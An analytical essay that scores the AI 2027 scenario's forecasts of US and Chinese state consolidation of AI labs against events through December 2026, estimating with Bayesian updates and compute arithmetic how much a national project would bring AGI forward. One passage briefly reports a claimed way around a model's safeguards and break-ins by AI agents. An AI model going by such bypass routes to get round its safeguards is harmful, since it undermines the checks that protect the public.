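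| White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) | August 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Officials join an Oversight Committee | October 2027 | January 2028 | August 2028 | February 2029 |

The only American step due by December 2026 at any of these paces, or even at the scenario's own, was the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain, which had a real counterpart in 2025. American laboratories remaining separate is therefore not evidence against *AI 2027*.

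The Chinese order is a closer case. It was overdue at 90 percent, just due at 75 percent and still three months away at 65 percent. An order from the autumn also might not appear yet in data on chips and data centers.

An absence like this should lower a forecaster's confidence, but not to zero. Suppose she gives a 50 percent chance that China will merge its laboratories on the scenario's schedule, and thinks such a merger would have had only a one-in-three chance of producing visible evidence by December 2026. The probability of seeing nothing by that date is then two-thirds if her forecast is right and 100 percent if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, her 50 percent should fall to 40 percent. If there is still no sign at the end of 2027, when a merger would have had a 90 percent chance of being visible, her original 50 percent should fall to about 9 percent.

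These dates assume the pace stays constant. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the pace stayed at 65 percent, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But it expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so its adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The later dates in the table could slip in the same way.

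The scenario's dates were also slightly out of date when it appeared. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later, and that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. A delay of some months is therefore weak evidence about whether the authors understood how governments behave.

### Why politics may run on a different clock

The pace figures come mainly from benchmark scores, revenue, valuations, computing power and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. None of them measures government action. The closest is a survey measure of public attention to AI, which the AI Futures Project calls its biggest predictive error. The survey showed no progress, although the group thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it chose a poor measure.

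Pentagon contracts, by contrast, came earlier than the scenario predicted. The first came two months after the scenario's publication, compared with about 19 months in the story. By the same arithmetic, military contracting ran at more than nine times the scenario's pace. That ratio is a poor guide to when Washington might merge laboratories, and the 75 percent pace for benchmarks and revenue is not much better.

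Many political events also follow a calendar. Americans vote in November of even-numbered years and China adopts a new plan every five years, however quickly AI improves. A scorer can allow for this by slowing only the events that depend on AI and keeping the government's reaction time the same. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff need clearances three months after Chinese spies steal its model. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the theft would happen in September 2027. If the government still takes three months to react, the clearances would follow in December 2027, one month earlier than in the table. For the American steps, the date of the triggering event therefore matters much more than the reaction time.

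The Chinese order is less closely tied to AI progress because it depends on hawks persuading one man that the race to AGI matters, so one could reasonably leave its date unadjusted. In that case, the prediction was already five months late in December 2026, and the failure counts almost fully against it.

The authors graded this prediction themselves. Their February review covered only 2025, when the scenario has no major government step. In August they called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". They said they weren't China experts but would probably have heard about a consolidation. They judged the prediction by its original date, four months before it was due at Kokotajlo's 75 percent pace.

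They also found that the story was about right on the circumstances behind the Chinese decision. China's best models were about seven months behind America's, compared with six in the story, and the estimate that China had 12 percent of the world's compute still seemed reasonable. Chinese laboratories faced roughly the predicted disadvantage, but the state didn't respond as predicted. The wrong prediction is therefore more informative than it would be if China had been unexpectedly strong.

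### Which triggers have occurred

In the story, a model's striking hacking ability and the theft of its weights prompt the American steps of early 2027. The hacking ability had arrived by April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview. The company kept the model out of general release because of its power in cybersecurity and offered it only to a small group of companies, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). If Mythos Preview counts as the equivalent of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the hacking ability came ten months before the scenario's date, even though AI progress as a whole was behind schedule.

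The strongest American response came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

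The letter didn't explain the security concern, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic said the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do much the same.

While the order lasted, officials decided who could use a frontier model, which fits joint direction. The ban on foreign employees resembles the clearance rule in *AI 2027*, which removes some non-Americans from OpenBrain's work. But the order did not pool any resources, and it took two leading models out of use.

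Later responses were milder. The White House answered a series of break-ins by AI agents with a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. In early December, three US cybersecurity and intelligence offices issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and hacking, according to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter. The government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The laboratories were cooperating on a common defense while still competing on models.

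It is less clear whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. The AI Futures Project discussed the laboratories' security in its August grading and reported no theft, but a company and a government might both keep a theft secret. The group also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably less secure than OpenBrain is in mid-2026 in the scenario, because they weren't secure against current AI agents. There is therefore no reason to think a theft has become less likely than the scenario assumed.

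The limited American response is roughly what *AI 2027* suggests would follow from the hacking ability alone, since the president in that scenario at first only adds security terms to a contract. The response fits Aschenbrenner's forecast somewhat less well, because he expects a frightening demonstration to set off a merged project. Aschenbrenner's defenders could reply that the break-ins of 2026 hit companies and didn't disable critical infrastructure, so the shock he had in mind hasn't happened.

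The trigger for the DPA plan, AI that makes research 25 times faster, was still far away. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's employees had reported about a fourfold speedup in an April survey, but he thought they were probably overestimating. Both figures cover only coding, and the effect on research as a whole would be smaller.

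The DPA plan also depends on one clear leader to receive the seized chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months in early 2026. A president would first have to choose which company to give the chips to, and the others would have a good argument that their models were just as strong.

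In China the trigger is a change of mind among the top leaders, which outsiders can judge only by what those leaders say and do. In July 2026, when the order was due by the original date, President Xi called for open-source AI and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs, according to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026). Graylin and colleagues report that the laboratories were meanwhile earning a growing share of their revenue abroad. Companies that depend on foreign customers have a commercial reason to resist joining a secret state project. The state could overrule them, but there was no sign by that summer that it had done so.

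### What a national project would add

Even if a merger happens, it may change a forecast less than you would expect from the name "Manhattan Project". The most useful public estimate is still Berg and Ho's from July 2025. They assumed a government-initiated project that consolidates private AI resources and matches the peak GDP share of the Manhattan Project (about $122 billion a year) or Apollo (about $244 billion).

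They then estimated how large a model such a project could train by the end of 2027, using two methods:

- **From the budget.** The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, and this improves by 30 percent a year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, using faster 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
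- **From the chip market.** If Nvidia's sales keep growing on trend, the United States will have about 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho calculate that using them for 100 days would give around 3 × 10^29 operations.

Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between these results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times the compute used for the largest model at the time they wrote. They had expected training runs to reach this size around the end of the decade, so the project would get there about two years early.

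Berg and Ho think the government could find the 7.4 gigawatts that 27 million H100 equivalents would need, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Private spending has already met one of the three conditions. The four largest American technology companies planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, almost three times the Apollo benchmark. Not all of this buys AI compute, but half of it would still exceed the benchmark. But the government didn't start this buildout, and nobody has consolidated it.

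A forecaster who already includes current private spending should therefore not add two more years for a national project. About one of those years comes from consolidation alone, which would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five even with no extra power and the same fraction of chips used for its largest training run. The other year depends on the project getting more power and using a larger fraction of its chips for that run.

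### Converting a merger into months

A merger immediately gives one project compute that it would otherwise have reached later through ordinary growth. The time gained, in years, is the logarithm of the factor by which compute increases divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If a project's compute normally grows fourfold a year, a fourfold increase moves it ahead by one year, and a fivefold increase by about 14 months.

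The DPA plan in *AI 2027* raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, a factor of 2.5. In the scenario's hardware forecast, Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year, because the world's stock of chips grows 2.25 times and the company's share of it 1.5 times. At that rate, the plan saves about nine months:

log 2.5 ÷ log 3.4 = 0.75 years

The same method works with real-world measured shares. OpenAI probably had 20 to 27 percent of American compute at the end of 2026, and the DPA plan would bring the leading project's share to about 71 percent.

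| Merger | Increase in the project's compute | Normal growth per year | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consolidation (Berg and Ho) | 4 to 5 times | 4 times | 12 to 14 months |
| DPA plan in *AI 2027* | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | 9 months |
| DPA plan, at OpenAI's expected growth in 2026 | 2.5 times | 4 times | 8 months |
| From OpenAI's share in late 2026 to 71 percent | 2.6 to 3.6 times | 3.4 times | 9 to 12 months |

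The faster the leading company grows without help, the less a merger adds. The gain also comes only once, because a government can't merge the same data centers twice. Afterward the project can grow only about as fast as the national stock of chips, whereas the company might have kept increasing its share of that stock on its own, so part of the gain could disappear within a few years.

A merger would increase the leading project's compute by a larger factor in China, where that project probably has only 6 to 14 percent of the compute available to Chinese users, but from a much lower starting point. If one project had received 75 percent of the chips inside China in mid-2026, it would have had about 1.9 million H100e. OpenAI was probably using about 3.5 million by then, if its compute grew steadily toward the fourfold increase expected for the year. A Chinese merger would therefore do more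 to narrow China's lag than to bring forward the world's first AGI.

### From a possible gain to an expected shift

A forecaster who isn't sure a merger will happen should multiply the gain by its probability. If a merger would save 12 months and has a 10 percent chance of happening in time, the expected shift is 1.2 months, or about five weeks. With the nine months from the DPA plan, it is less than four weeks. The 10 percent is only an example, but even at 30 percent the expected shift is under four months, while the authors' own forecasts for AGI are uncertain by years.

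In this example, there is a 90 percent chance of no change and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives a year earlier. The average shift is about five weeks, so someone planning for the worst case could miss the possible one-year shift by looking only at the average. A forecaster who publishes a full range of dates should move a tenth of the probability one year earlier and leave the rest unchanged.

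This calculation assumes that a gain in compute produces an equal gain in progress, but *AI 2027* attributes only about half of past progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If a merger did nothing to improve algorithms, a 12-month gain in compute would be worth about six months of progress, and the expected shift would fall to less than three weeks. The real figure is probably between these two, because researchers also use compute to test new algorithms. Moving staff, securing buildings and adapting software would also take time, which could use up much of the gain if AGI were already close.

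The phrase "in time" is a serious restriction because, in *AI 2027*, AI has fully automated coding by March 2027, five months before the White House draws up its DPA plan. A merger triggered this way would come too late to bring forward the automation of coding, the milestone the AI Futures Project's forecasts focus on. It could only speed up the later steps toward superintelligence.

### Common errors

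The order that created the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project but gives officials no authority over private laboratories. A forecaster who took the comparison to mean that a national project had begun would mistakenly treat the merger as nearly certain and move the forecast date of AGI by a year instead of five weeks.

Stargate's $500 billion is private money, though some reporters took it for government spending. Adding it to a forecast as a public contribution would count the same chips twice, because estimates of private capital spending already include them.

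China's AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025, promotes AI adoption. China could meet the policy's targets for smart devices and AI agents without its laboratories coming any closer to pooling their chips. Someone who mistook the policy for the AGI push in *AI 2027* would wrongly conclude that the push had begun almost a year early.

It would have been wrong to count the absence of a DPA plan in December 2026 as a failed prediction, because the scenario's date for the plan was still eight months away, or 17 months away at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. It is equally wrong to keep postponing the deadline by lowering the pace each time a predicted step fails to appear. The pace has to come from measurements of AI progress, and the scorer should set it before checking what governments did.

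**A timeline forecast that includes state speedups should also include state delays.** Governments slowed AI down several times in 2026. The Commerce Department's order took two of Anthropic's models offline, and Texas suspended approvals of data center gas plants for two months. A war over Taiwan might push Washington to start a national project, but Berg and Ho point out that it could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

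The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easy to misuse. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for nontechnical slowdowns, but in August 2026 the project acknowledged that its authors hadn't thought much about this and that some had assumed the opposite. It now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Anyone who adjusts these dates for a possible merger therefore has to adjust for possible delays as well. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance of a merger that saves 12 months and a 20 percent chance of a government pause that adds six, the expected gain and loss are both 1.2 months, and the average date doesn't change.
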